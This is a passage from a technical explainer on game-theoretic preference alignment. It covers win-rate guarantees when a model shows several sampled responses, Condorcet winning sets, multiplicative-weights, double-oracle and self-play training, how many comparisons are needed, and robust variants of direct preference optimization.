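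These figures can't be calculated from the preference matrix alone. Suppose half of users rank A over B over C and the other half rank C over B over A. Every entry in the matrix is 0.5, and the same is true for a second population in which all six rankings are equally common. But if the policy offers A and C, nobody in the first population prefers B to both, while a third of users in the second do. A developer therefore needs to know which of k + 1 responses people like best. Some pipelines already collect such data. Charikar and colleagues cite one that asked labellers to rank four to nine responses at once.

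### Sampling again from an NLHF policy

Drawing more responses from an NLHF policy may not raise its guaranteed win rate. Suppose 60% of users prefer A and 40% prefer B. A is the Condorcet winner, so NLHF without a KL penalty always plays A. If we draw k responses, all of them are A, and an opponent that plays B still wins with the 40% who prefer B. The guarantee is 0.60 for any k. With a 51–49 split, it would be 0.51.

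Now take two draws from a policy that plays A with probability 0.55. An opponent that plays B wins only if both draws are A and the user prefers B, which has probability 0.55² × 0.40 = 0.121. An opponent that plays A wins with probability 0.45² × 0.60 ≈ 0.122. The guarantee is therefore about 0.88.

Part of this gain comes from the treatment of identical responses. Cai and Zheng take "always A" as the NLHF policy, which is correct when a tie counts as half a win. If a tie counts as a full win because the identical response also satisfies the user, even a policy that gives a single response can guarantee 0.76 by playing A 60% of the time. Ties can also be broken at random. In that case, if the best response appears three times, twice from the policy and once from the opponent, the policy wins two times in three.

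| Policy | Guarantee if an identical response satisfies the user | Guarantee if ties are broken at random |
|---|---|---|
| One response, always A | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| One response, A 60% of the time | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| Two responses, always A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Two draws, A 55% of the time | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Two draws, A 80% of the time | 0.74 | 0.67 |

With random tie-breaking, the best guarantee is exactly k/(k+1) for every population. The best policy for two draws then plays A 80% of the time, and its advantage over repeating A shrinks from 28 percentage points to 7. Counting identical responses as satisfying makes sense if the aim is to give users something they like, while random tie-breaking is closer to how an arena would score the contest.

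A KL penalty preserves some variety. With τ = 0.1 and a reference policy that plays A and B equally often, NLHF plays A 73% of the time, and two draws guarantee 0.79 if an identical response satisfies the user. At τ = 0.01, the policy almost always plays A, and the guarantee falls back to 0.60. Adding more players to the training game doesn't necessarily help. Cai and Zheng note that the NLHF policy is still an equilibrium if each player's payoff is its average win rate over the others.

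The variety lowers the win rate when users see fewer responses than the developer planned for. In another of Cai and Zheng's examples, a share k/(k+1) of users prefer A, which is 90% when k = 9. The equilibrium policy then plays A only 56% of the time, because nine draws will almost certainly include it anyway. When a user sees only one response, the same policy wins 32% of the time against an opponent that always plays A, counting ties as half. Cai and Zheng prove that a policy trained for k draws guarantees a win rate of at least ℓ/(k+1) when the user sees only ℓ of them, which is 10% for a policy trained for nine draws and sampled once. A developer should therefore decide before training how many responses the product will display.

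### Fixed sets of responses

The opponent in these results doesn't know which k responses the policy will draw. If the policy always offers the same set, an opponent can look for a response that beats it. Voting theorists call a set of alternatives a *Condorcet winning set* if, for every outside alternative, fewer than half of the voters prefer it to every member of the set (some definitions allow exactly half). More generally, a set, or committee, is *α-undominated* if that share is below α for every outside alternative. A robustly aligned policy is a randomized version of such a committee, with α = 1 − f(k).

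A single alternative can lose to another by almost everyone's vote, as in the long cycles described earlier, and sets of two can also fail. For years the best general result was a set whose size grew with the logarithm of the number of alternatives. Later work implied that 32 alternatives are always enough. *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (2024) proved that six are enough, and *A few good choices* (2025) reduced the number to five.

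*An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority* (Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2026) gives a short version of the proof. For any distribution D over the alternatives, let a voter's *rank* for an alternative be the probability that the voter prefers it to a random draw from D. Fix a threshold t between 0 and 1.

1. A fixed-point theorem shows that some D gives no alternative a rank above t among more than 1 − t of the voters.
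2. Draw k alternatives from this D. Say that a draw covers a voter if everything the voter likes better has a rank above t. All k draws fail to cover a given voter with probability at most tᵏ, so some particular set of k leaves at most a share tᵏ of voters uncovered.
3. A voter who prefers an outside alternative to the whole set must either be uncovered or give that alternative a rank above t. The share of such voters is at most 1 − t + tᵏ.

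For k = 5 the best threshold is about 0.67, which makes this share about 0.465. Five fixed responses can therefore guarantee a win rate of at least 53.5%, even against an opponent who sees all five before replying.

A fixed set is still much weaker than a random one. *MILP the Gap* (Zilberstein, Martins and Berker, 2026) describes the known limit: in some populations, for any set of k alternatives, almost 2/(k+1) of voters prefer some single other alternative to everything in the set. For k = 3, suppose users form two equal camps, each with its own long cycle of favourite variants. With three responses, one camp gets at most one variant from its cycle. An opponent can then win nearly all of that camp, or almost half of all users, by giving the variant that beats it.

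| Responses offered | Fixed set: always possible | Fixed set: upper limit in general | Random set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Nobody knows whether three or four alternatives always suffice for a Condorcet winning set, but the leading conjecture is that three do. Zilberstein and colleagues confirmed this by exhaustive computation for elections with up to eight alternatives and any number of voters. Epoch AI's *Condorcet Winning Sets* lists finding a counterexample as an unsolved problem, and *Elections, Fractional Dichromatic Number and Domination in Tournaments and Digraphs* (Colinot and Newman, 2026) shows that the question is equivalent to one about directed graphs. A language model has far more than eight possible responses, so five is still the smallest number known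 to suffice for it.

### When the opponent also offers several responses

The guarantee above one half depends on the opponent offering fewer responses than the policy. If the opponent offers ℓ responses, each beats all k of the policy's responses with probability at most 1/(k+1), so the probability that at least one does is at most ℓ/(k+1). The same equilibrium policy therefore guarantees a win rate of (k + 1 − ℓ)/(k+1). Five responses are enough to guarantee winning half the time against three, but with three responses each, this guarantee is only 0.25.

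Cai and Zheng also show that no method can guarantee more than k/(k+ℓ) in general, which is 0.50 for three against three. The best guarantee against an arbitrary set of several responses is unknown. If the opponent draws its responses independently from a single policy, however, k/(k+ℓ) is achievable, although this may require a different policy from the one for ℓ = 1. So when two competing products each show four samples, the best win rate either can guarantee is one half.

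The formula k/(k+ℓ) is also the policy's share of the responses on the screen. Under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to choices among several responses, a user who finds all responses equally good picks one at random. Every policy then wins exactly k/(k+ℓ) of the time, even if it shows the same text k times. So a high win rate with many samples doesn't by itself show that the samples are varied or useful. An evaluator can check this by also comparing the policy with an opponent that shows the same number of responses.

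### Who chooses among the responses?

All of these guarantees assume that only the user's favourite response counts. Users may not want to read nine answers, and the later ones add little. Going from one response to two raises the general guarantee by 17 percentage points, while going from nine to ten raises it by less than one. Two or three responses is probably the useful range for most products.

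A developer could have another model choose instead of the user. Cai and Zheng suggest a small model that predicts the user's choice from the user's characteristics and past interactions, and warn that its errors would weaken the guarantee. The selector must use information about the individual user. If it picks the response with the highest general reward score, the policy and selector together are equivalent to a policy that gives one response. An opponent can copy that whole system, so the guaranteed win rate again can't exceed one half, however many responses the selector considers.

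Cai and Zheng ran no experiments with language models, so it is unknown how much of the guarantee holds with real users and imperfect selectors. An easy first test, based on the 60/40 example, would be to sample an existing model several times and measure how often users prefer a later sample to the first.

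## How is a maximin policy computed?

A developer with a short list of opponents can give each one a weight and train against the weighted mixture. If the set is too large to list, the developer has to search for strong opponents during training. If every policy is a possible opponent, the developer can train a policy against itself. In all three cases, the solution is usually a mixture of policies, and the last policy trained can be much worse than that mixture.

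### Reweighting a short list

For a small table of win rates, a linear program gives the exact maximin policy. As Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, point out, this fails when the table is unknown or too large, and a language model has far too many possible responses. But developers do know how to train a model to win against a fixed mixture of opponents. The *multiplicative-weights* method needs nothing else. For K opponents and a step size η, it works as follows:

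1. Give every opponent a weight of 1/K.
2. Train a policy to win as often as possible against the weighted mixture.
3. Measure the policy's win rate against each opponent, multiply that opponent's weight by exp(−η · win rate), and rescale the weights so that they add up to one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds, then return an equal mixture of the T policies.

Step 3 shifts weight towards the opponents that the latest policy beats least often. In the three-group example with opponents B and C and a step size of 2, the first rounds are:

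| Round | Weight on B | Weight on C | Best reply | Share of A in the average so far | Guarantee of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | B | 0 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 | B | 0 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.27 | A | 0.33 | 0.550 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.38 | B | 0.25 | 0.538 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.27 | A | 0.40 | 0.560 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.38 | B | 0.49 | 0.574 |

In round 1, B wins 50% of the time against B and 75% against C, so the ratio of B's weight to C's grows by a factor of exp(2 × 0.25), or about 1.65. B is the best reply until the weight on opponent B passes 0.70, after which A is. From round 3 on, the weights alternate between two values and the replies alternate between A and B. The average of the replies therefore approaches the maximin policy, which mixes A and B equally and guarantees a win rate of 0.575.

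The weights depend on the policies' total wins so far against each opponent. Because B's weight stays between 0.50 and 0.73, the total wins against B and against C never differ by more than half a win. After 100 rounds, the average policy's win rates against the two therefore differ by at most 0.005.

To use the average policy, the developer saves the model from every round and picks one at random for each prompt. The guarantee does not cover a single model made by averaging the saved models' parameters.

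### Why the final weights are not enough

Training one last model against the weights may not produce a maximin policy. In the example, that model would always play A or always play B, depending on the round, with a guarantee of 0.40 or 0.50.

More accurate weights do not help. Against the least favourable mixture, 70% B and 30% C, A and B each win 57.5% of the time, and so does every mixture of A and B, so training against those weights gives no reason to prefer equal shares. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) makes the same observation about a robot that has to avoid hidden sensors. The safe choice is to pick at random among several routes, so the best single route against the worst distribution of sensors is generally not safe.

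A KL penalty on the policy removes the tie by leaving only one best reply to the least favourable mixture. The result can still be very sensitive to the mixture's weights. Suppose the reference policy plays A and B equally often and the weight on B is 0.68 instead of 0.70. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, the trained policy plays A 47.5% of the time, close to the correct 50%, but with a coefficient of 0.01 it plays A only 27% of the time.

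### How many rounds are needed

The theory depends on the regret of the opponents' weights, which is a different quantity from the policy's regret in earlier sections. It measures how much lower the policies' average win rate would have been if the opponent side had used its best single opponent in every round. Freund and Schapire prove that, with a step size of ln(1 + √(2 ln K / T)), the regret per round is at most

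Δ = √(2 ln K / T) + (ln K)/T.

The guarantee of the average policy follows in three steps:

1. A best reply wins at least v(Q) against any mixture of the opponents, because v(Q) is what it wins against the least favourable one. So the policies' average win rate against the changing mixture is at least v(Q).
2. By the regret bound, the average win rate against each single opponent is at least v(Q) − Δ.
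3. The average of the policies' win rates against an opponent is the win rate of the average policy. So the average policy has a guarantee of at least v(Q) − Δ.

If training falls short of the best reply by up to δ in each round, the same steps give v(Q) − Δ − δ, so imperfect training lowers the bound by no more than δ.

For Δ = 0.03, the bound requires about 5,300 rounds with 10 opponents and 15,800 with 1,000. A hundred times as many opponents need only three times as many rounds, because the required number grows with the logarithm of K. The bound is pessimistic. For two opponents and 100 rounds it allows an error of 0.125, while the run above was within 0.002. However, that run used a step size of 2, much larger than the theorem's 0.11. Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, prove a bound for any fixed step size up to 1, but it includes an error term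 that is proportional to the step size and does not shrink with more rounds. A step size of 2 works in the example because there are only two opponents to balance.

Running 5,300 complete training runs of a large model would be too expensive for any developer. A developer would more likely update the weights on the opponents every few training steps while continuing to train the same policy, although the bound then depends on how closely the policy adapts to the changing weights.

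When each training run takes a lot of compute, it is better to make more use of each reply. McMahan and colleagues' *single-oracle* method keeps a table of all the policies trained so far, solves the small game defined by that table exactly, and trains the next policy against the resulting mixture of opponents. An *oracle* is any procedure that returns a best reply. In the example, the reply to equal weights is policy B. Policy B does worst against opponent B, and the reply to that opponent is policy A. The worst mixture of opponents for policies A and B together is 70% B and 30% C. No new policy does better against this mixture, so the method stops with the exact solution after three replies.

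The method also gives a lower and an upper bound on v(Q). The lower bound is the guarantee of the best mixture of the policies found so far, and the upper bound is the latest reply's win rate against the current opponents. When the bounds are 0.01 apart, more training can improve the guarantee by at most 0.01.

### Searching for new opponents

Some opponent sets are too large to list, such as every model that a competitor could fine-tune from a given base model. McMahan and colleagues ran into this with sensors. Two sensors in 100 possible positions give 4,950 combinations, and an adversary with more sensors would have many more. Their *double-oracle* method lists only the opponents that turn out to matter:

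1. Start with one policy and one opponent.
2. Measure the win rate of every policy found so far against every opponent found so far, and solve this small game. The solution is a mixture of policies and a mixture of opponents.
3. Train a new policy against the mixture of opponents, and a new opponent from the permitted set against the mixture of policies.
4. Add both to the table and return to step 2. Stop when neither does better than what the table already contains.

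If both sides can use any policy, they can share one list of policies. In the three-group example, suppose the list starts with only C. The best reply to C is B, so B is added. Because B beats C, the solution of the game between them is to always play B, and the best reply to that is A. Once all three are on the list, the solution is the maximal lottery, and the search ends because nothing beats it. A developer who trained only against the latest model would keep cycling from C to B to A and back to C.

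The search had to find every response in this example. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi et al., 2017) notes that this is the worst case, and that it occurs in rock-paper-scissors. The paper also cites evidence that in many games the solution uses a small fraction of the available strategies. The voting simulations described earlier also suggest this. But the search may add many opponents that the final mixture doesn't use.

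Lanctot and colleagues replaced the exact replies with policies trained by deep reinforcement learning and called the result *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO). The developer chooses how to weight the opponents in the table. Putting all the weight on the newest opponent gives the endless circle described above. Equal weights give *fictitious play*, a method from the early 1950s, and taking the weights from the solution of the small game gives double oracle. Lanctot and colleagues worried that policies trained only against that solution would be weak against other opponents, so they gave every policy in the table a minimum weight. In the example, this would have kept C in training after adding B removed it from the solution.

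Exact replies are rarely practical, as *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) points out, so PSRO uses strong approximate ones. This makes its stopping rule less reliable. A weak opponent reply is more dangerous than a weak policy reply, which only makes the policy worse than it could be. If the search for an opponent misses the policy's weaknesses, the developer may conclude that it has none. The measured guarantee is then too high, and the table doesn't show the error.

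*Back to Blackwell* (2026) calls the search for a best-responding adversary infeasible at the scale of current foundation models and instead uses a KL penalty to keep the adversary near a reference policy. With that penalty and a single preference matrix, the developer can use the soft minimum derived earlier instead of training an adversary, but the soft minimum protects poorly against rare responses. Another option is to use oracles that need less compute. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), a language model writes each new policy as a readable program, which avoids a reinforcement-learning run. This method is better suited to games with simple strategies than to free-text generation.

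### How large the mixture has to be

A mixture of thousands of saved models would be impractical to deploy, but a good one can be much smaller. Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, prove that against K opponents, an equal mixture of

k ≥ ln K / (2ε²)

responses (with repeats allowed) has a guarantee within ε of the best possible. Althöfer proved a similar result independently in 1994. The proof is short:

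1. Draw k responses at random from an exact maximin policy.
2. For any one opponent, the average win rate of the k responses falls short of v(Q) by ε or more with probability at most exp(−2kε²). This is Hoeffding's inequality for averages of independent numbers between 0 and 1.
3. If k is larger than ln K / (2ε²), this probability is below 1/K, so the expected number of opponents for which it happens is below one.
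4. Some draw of k responses must therefore fall short against none of them.

With many prompts, each "response" in this argument is a whole model that gives one fixed answer to every prompt.

The result is less useful for short lists, because linear programming theory already guarantees an exact maximin policy that mixes at most K such models. With 10 opponents and ε = 0.03, Lipton and Young's formula gives 1,280 models, whereas an exact solution needs at most 10. At this precision, the formula gives a number smaller than K only when there are more than about 4,700 opponents.

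This result becomes useful when the opponents are all possible texts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ texts of 100 tokens, but an equal mixture of about 58,000 responses can come within 0.10 of the best guaranteed win rate against all of them. The mixture can be this small because the number of responses needed grows with the logarithm of the number of texts, which is proportional to their length.

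Althöfer's version applies to any mixture, including a poor one. According to a review of *Computing sparse approximations deterministically* (1996), it gives a small mixture whose win rate against every opponent is within ε of the original's, and that paper provides an algorithm for finding the small mixture. A developer who has saved 5,000 models from a multiplicative-weights run could use the algorithm to discard most of them.

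### One policy playing itself

When every policy is a possible opponent, a developer can approximate a maximin policy by training one model against itself. Swamy and colleagues prove that if a learning algorithm plays against its own current policy in each round, and its regret per round shrinks to zero, then the average of its policies approaches a maximal lottery at the same rate. The developer therefore doesn't need to train two models against each other, which they point out is unstable.

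Their proof imagines two copies of the algorithm that start with the same policy. Because P(y beats y') + P(y' beats y) = 1, both copies receive the same feedback and make the same update, so they remain identical and the second is redundant. The result also follows directly from the definition of regret. Let π_t be the policy in round t and R the regret per round:

1. The policy wins exactly half the time against itself in every round.
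2. By the definition of regret, no single response would have won more than 1/2 + R on average against π₁, …, π_T.
3. That average is the response's win rate against the average policy. So the average policy wins at least 1/2 − R of the time against every response, and therefore against every opponent.

With multiplicative weights, the update for a single prompt is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · win rate of y against π_t).

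In practice, the developer samples several responses to the same prompt, has a judge compare them with one another, and uses each response's share of wins as its reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. This requires at least two responses per prompt, whereas a reward model can score a single response.

The convergence bound is not informative for long texts. For a policy that makes H choices in sequence from a vocabulary of size |A|, Swamy and colleagues bound the error after T rounds by 8H√(log|A| / T), with preferences scaled from −1 to 1. With 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the bound drops below 1 only after about 7 million rounds. They also prove that when one policy beats all the others by a clear margin, the error shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/T apart from logarithmic factors.

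### The last policy and the average

The self-play theorem is about the average policy, but developers usually deploy the last one. In the three-group example, the last one gets worse. Write π\* for the maximal lottery, which wins exactly half the time against everything here. The update changes the divergence KL(π\* ‖ π_t) by

log Σ π_t(y) exp(η · w(y)) − η/2,

where w(y) is the win rate of y against π_t. The average of w(y) under π_t is 1/2, because the policy ties with itself, and the logarithm of an average of exponentials is never below the average of the exponents. So the change is never negative, and every update moves the policy further from the maximal lottery unless it is already there. The policy circles outward while its average settles down.

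Swamy and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot on preferences of this kind. Each final position loses to positions in the slice of the circle just ahead of it, and within a slice, positions further from the centre are better. During training, the robot's final position swept out full circles. This is the right behaviour on average, but a developer who stopped training at any one point would have a robot that always goes to roughly the same place and loses to an opponent one slice ahead. With three options and three groups of raters, the averaged policy almost exactly matched the maximal lottery, while a policy trained on a reward model typically ended up choosing a single option.

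Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026), in *COMAL*, consider it impractical to average many saved language models, so they modify the algorithm to make the last policy converge. COMAL first solves the NLHF game with its KL penalty, where the last policy converges. It then makes the solution the new reference policy and solves the game again. No repetition moves the policy further from a maximal lottery, as measured by KL divergence. In the three-group example with a uniform starting policy and τ = 0.1, the first solution has a guarantee of 0.475. The second plays A, B and C with probabilities 0.528, 0.255 and 0.217 and has a guarantee of 0.483. In a synthetic game with three responses, COMAL was the only one of five methods to reach the equilibrium.

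The proof assumes that the starting policy gives nonzero probability to exactly the responses that the equilibrium uses. Moving the reference policy also means that the penalty no longer serves its original purpose, which was to keep the model close to one that developers already trust. Liu and colleagues report that their models remained stable, but a developer who uses the penalty as a safety measure should be cautious about removing it in stages.

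*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts self-play methods by whether the average policy or the last policy converges. It measures progress by the *duality gap*, which is the best win rate any opponent can achieve against the policy minus the policy's worst win rate. Without a KL penalty, the gap is one minus twice the worst win rate, so a gap of 0.05 means a worst win rate of 0.475. Computing the gap requires finding the strongest opponent, the same search that makes double oracle compute-intensive.

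### Why self-play fails for a restricted set

Self-play works because both sides choose from the same policies. If the opponents are five released models, the policy being trained isn't one of them, and tying with itself doesn't measure how well it does against them.

In the three-group example, suppose the only opponents are B and C. Self-play doesn't take this restriction into account, so it approaches the maximal lottery. That policy wins at least 50% of the time against any opponent, but it wins only 50% against each of B and C, although 57.5% is possible.

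Self-play has a worse problem when the policy is restricted. In the earlier example, the policy cannot give response A but its opponents can. Self-play therefore only compares B and C, and it ends with always playing B, since B beats C. That policy wins only 35% of the time against A. Another policy guarantees a win rate of 42.5%, but self-play cannot find it because A never appears in training.

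Multiplicative weights and double oracle don't need symmetry, so they are the natural choices in both cases. Handling adversaries who can also change the preferences requires more players, as in the four-player algorithm in the next section.

### How many comparisons are needed

All of these methods treat win rates as known, but a developer has to estimate them from comparisons. Suppose the estimates for all K opponents should be within ε of the truth, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, an estimate from n independent comparisons misses by more than ε with probability at most 2exp(−2nε²). The chance that any of the K estimates misses is at most K times that, so it is enough to have

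n = ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²)

comparisons per opponent. For an error of 0.03 with 95% confidence:

| Opponents | Comparisons per opponent | Total | Average lowest estimate with 500 comparisons each, if every true win rate is 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 3,300 | 33,000 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 4,600 | 460,000 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 5,900 | 5.9 million | 0.43 |

The number of comparisons per opponent grows slowly as opponents are added, so the total grows only slightly faster than the number of opponents. Hoeffding's inequality gives somewhat more comparisons than necessary. The normal approximation gives about 2,200 per opponent for 10 opponents and 4,600 for 1,000. Double oracle needs more comparisons because it estimates a win rate for every pair of policy and opponent. With 20 policies and 20 opponents, Hoeffding's inequality gives 5,400 comparisons for each of the 400 pairs,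 or about 2.2 million in total.

The win-rate estimates for different opponents do not need to be independent for this calculation, so a developer can generate one set of responses from the policy and compare it with every opponent's responses to the same prompts. This avoids generating new policy responses for each opponent, but every comparison must still be judged.

Most of the judging is wasted on opponents that the policy beats easily. After 500 comparisons against each of 1,000 opponents, all the estimated win rates are within about 0.10 of the true ones with 95% confidence. The developer can then drop every opponent whose estimate is more than 0.21 above the lowest and use the remaining comparisons on the rest.

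More comparisons reduce only sampling error. If the judge is a language model that favours long answers, the estimated win rates converge to the wrong values. A fixed dataset also lacks comparisons for some responses, and how serious this problem is depends on the data's coverage.

### The lowest estimate is too low

The last column of the table shows a bias that affects any measured guarantee. Suppose a policy wins exactly half the time against each of 100 opponents, and the developer makes 500 comparisons with each. Each estimated win rate has a standard error of 0.022. The lowest of 100 independent estimates is on average about 2.5 standard errors below the true rate, which puts it at about 0.44. The policy would therefore appear weaker against one opponent than it is, and adding more opponents would make the lowest estimate even lower on average.

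Selecting the policy with the highest estimate creates the opposite bias. If 20 saved models all win half the time against one opponent, and each model's win rate is estimated from 500 comparisons, the highest estimate averages 0.54. Picking the model with the highest measured guarantee combines the two biases, and the net bias can be upward or downward.

Evaluating on new data removes much of the problem. The developer uses one set of comparisons to choose the model and find its hardest opponent, then estimates the win rate against that opponent from new comparisons. In the example with 100 equal opponents, the new estimate averages 0.50, the true win rate.

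This estimate can be too high if the wrong opponent looked hardest in the first set of comparisons. Suppose the policy wins 45% of comparisons against one opponent and 50% against each of the other 99. With 500 comparisons per opponent, the hardest opponent has the lowest estimated win rate only about 40% of the time, so the fresh estimate averages about 48% when the true guarantee is 45%. Retesting the ten opponents with the lowest estimates, instead of only the lowest, helps because those ten include the hardest opponent more than 80% of the time. Ten is also few enough to test each with several thousand new comparisons.

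Drawing fresh comparisons in each round also helps during training. The multiplicative weights algorithm adds up the measured win rates over all rounds, so independent errors partly cancel. If the developer reuses the same 500 comparisons in every round, an opponent that looked hard by chance looks hard every time, and the policy learns to fit sampling error.

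## What if the preferences themselves are uncertain?

The objectives so far protect a policy against an unknown opponent but treat the preference matrix as known. In practice, a developer estimates the matrix from a limited number of judgments, and future users may not share the annotators' tastes. Researchers have therefore proposed many robust training methods in which an adversary can change the preferences, the prompts or the mix of annotators. Few of these methods also let the adversary change the opponent.

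Most of them modify *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a policy on recorded comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. For a comparison in which the annotator preferred y⁺ to y⁻, DPO computes the margin

m = β · [log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))]

and minimizes the average of −log σ(m). The margin works like the difference between two Bradley–Terry scores, and a margin of zero everywhere means that the policy is still the reference policy.

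*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) lets the adversary reweight the recorded comparisons. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri et al., 2025) lets it shift the whole distribution that the comparisons come from. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma et al., 2025) presents DPO-PRO, in which the adversary can change only the labels. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) combines changes to labels, prompts and annotator groups. MaxMin-RLHF and group robust preference optimization, both from 2024, protect the worst-off group of annotators.

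| Method | Opponent | Preference probabilities | Prompts | Group or criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash learning from human feedback | yes | no | no | no |
| Robust Nash Alignment, Ahmed and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no |
| *Back to Blackwell* | yes | no | no | criterion |
| Robust RLHF and DPO, Mandal and colleagues | no | by reweighting examples | yes | no |
| Wasserstein and KL DPO, Xu and colleagues | no | yes | yes | no |
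| DPO-PRO, Kim and colleagues | no | yes | no | no |
| TPO, Jian and Yang | no | yes | yes | group |
| MaxMin-RLHF, group robust preference optimization | no | no | no | group |

### Why robust DPO does not cover new opponents

None of the robust DPO methods in the table protects against a change of opponent. Their loss depends on how well the policy fits recorded comparisons, not on its win rate against an opponent. Under the Bradley–Terry model this does no harm, because the best response is the same for every opponent. When preferences are cyclic, a more robust DPO policy can be easier to beat.

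Suppose the data for the three-group example cover the pairs A–B, B–C and C–A equally, and the adversary can put all the weight on any pair. Scores cannot form a cycle, so in at least one pair the majority's choice scores no higher than the alternative. The loss on that pair is at least log 2, or about 0.693. Equal scores give exactly this loss on every pair, so leaving the reference policy unchanged minimizes the worst-case loss. If the reference policy plays C 80% of the time and A and B 10% each, it wins 31.5% of comparisons against B, while the maximal lottery would win 50%.

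### Reweighting the training examples

Mandal and colleagues want a model to keep its performance when the prompts change. They measure the change by *total variation distance*, the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into another. With a radius of ρ, the adversary can move a share ρ of the weight from the comparisons with the lowest loss to the one with the highest. Suppose a training batch has five comparisons with losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.6, which average 0.6. At ρ = 0.2, the adversary drops the easiest comparison and doubles the weight of the hardest, which raises the average to 0.9. The developer then takes an ordinary training step with the new weights.

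They apply this to DPO and to both stages of reinforcement learning from human feedback. The adversary reweights labelled comparisons while the reward model is being fitted, and prompts while the policy is being trained.

They trained reward models on 400,000 comparisons, starting from a 2-billion-parameter model, and tested them on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. Average accuracy was 72.3% with standard training and 72.9% at ρ = 0.2, a gain of about one standard error. Accuracy on reasoning rose from 66.8% to 71.4%, but accuracy on difficult chat prompts fell from 45.0% to 42.5%. More caution lowered the average to 61.0% at ρ = 0.4 and 46.4% at ρ = 1, where each training step uses only the hardest comparison in the batch, which may well be mislabeled.

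DPO tolerated larger radii. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations outside the training data, its accuracy rose from 61.1% to 64.4% at ρ = 0.4. Mandal and colleagues assume transitive preferences and leave robust versions of Nash-based training to future work.

Xu and colleagues measure the adversary's changes with two other distances. Their KL version weights each comparison in proportion to exp(loss/τ). The worst opponent in a KL ball has the same kind of formula, with responses in place of training examples. At τ = 1, the hardest of the five comparisons above gets 46% of the weight. Their other version uses the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far examples have to move, so the adversary can also alter an example slightly. They approximate this version by adding a penalty to the DPO loss that grows with how sensitive the loss is to changes in the example.

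This robustness may require more data. With n comparisons, their bound on the error in the policy's parameters shrinks like n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons, instead of four times as many. They leave open whether a better analysis would remove the difference.

In one experiment, GPT-2 was trained on preferences that mostly rewarded fearful text and then tested on preferences that increasingly rewarded angry text. DPO got much worse as the preferences shifted, while both robust versions stayed stable. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the KL version raised the score for following instructions from 0.62 to as much as 0.75 but lowered a multi-step reasoning score from 0.44 to 0.36 or less. The GPT-2 experiment tests a change of taste, which these methods are designed for, so it gives little evidence of how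 they would handle a new competitor.

### Changing only the labels

Kim and colleagues argue that an adversary who can change everything makes training too cautious, because it can put weight on prompts and responses that hardly ever occur. Uncertainty about prompts and responses shrinks as a developer collects more data, they argue, but disagreement and inconsistency in the labels persist. In DPO-PRO, the adversary can therefore change only the probability q that annotators prefer one response to the other, within a limit that has a simple solution:

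worst-case probability = q − √(ρ · q(1 − q)) if the policy favours the first response, and q + √(ρ · q(1 − q)) if it favours the second,

with values outside the range from 0 to 1 cut off. At ρ = 0.04, A's 65% majority over B shrinks to 55.5%, and C's 60% majority over A shrinks to 50.2%. A policy trained on either pair alone would aim for the smaller majority, and if the majority disappears, it would treat the pair as a tie. The adjustment requires almost no extra computation.

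DPO-PRO needs an estimate of q, such as the share of several annotators who preferred the response or a probability from a language-model judge. If the dataset contains only one yes-or-no label per pair, q is 0 or 1, the adjustment is zero, and the method reduces to ordinary DPO. A developer can avoid this by replacing the labels with values such as 0.95 and 0.05.

Jian and Yang handle yes-or-no labels by letting the adversary reverse a share ρ of them. Because −log σ(−m) exceeds −log σ(m) by exactly m, the worst-case loss is

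−log σ(m) + ρ · max(m, 0).

In ordinary DPO, a larger margin on a comparison always lowers the loss. The loss here instead has its minimum at a margin of m = log((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is 2.94 for ρ = 0.05. At ρ = 0.5 or more, the best margin is zero, so the policy learns nothing from the comparison.

Jian and Yang's method, published in October 2026, adds two more layers. One shifts the numerical representation of each prompt in the direction that raises the loss most, and the other gives more weight to the annotator groups with the highest losses. They keep the pairs of responses fixed because the dataset is fixed, so the method cannot protect against a competitor with new answers.

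One experiment used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, with shifts in all three layers at once. Accuracy for the worst-off group was 76.4% with DPO, 78.8% with the Wasserstein method and 79.9% with all three layers of TPO. The prompt layer alone reached 79.7%, so the other two added very little in this test.

### Protecting the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF and group robust preference optimization assume that annotators fall into groups with different preferences. As Xu and colleagues describe them, MaxMin-RLHF learns a separate reward function for each group and trains a policy to maximize the lowest reward across groups. Group robust preference optimization computes a DPO loss for each group and trains a policy to minimize the weighted sum of these losses under the worst-case weights.

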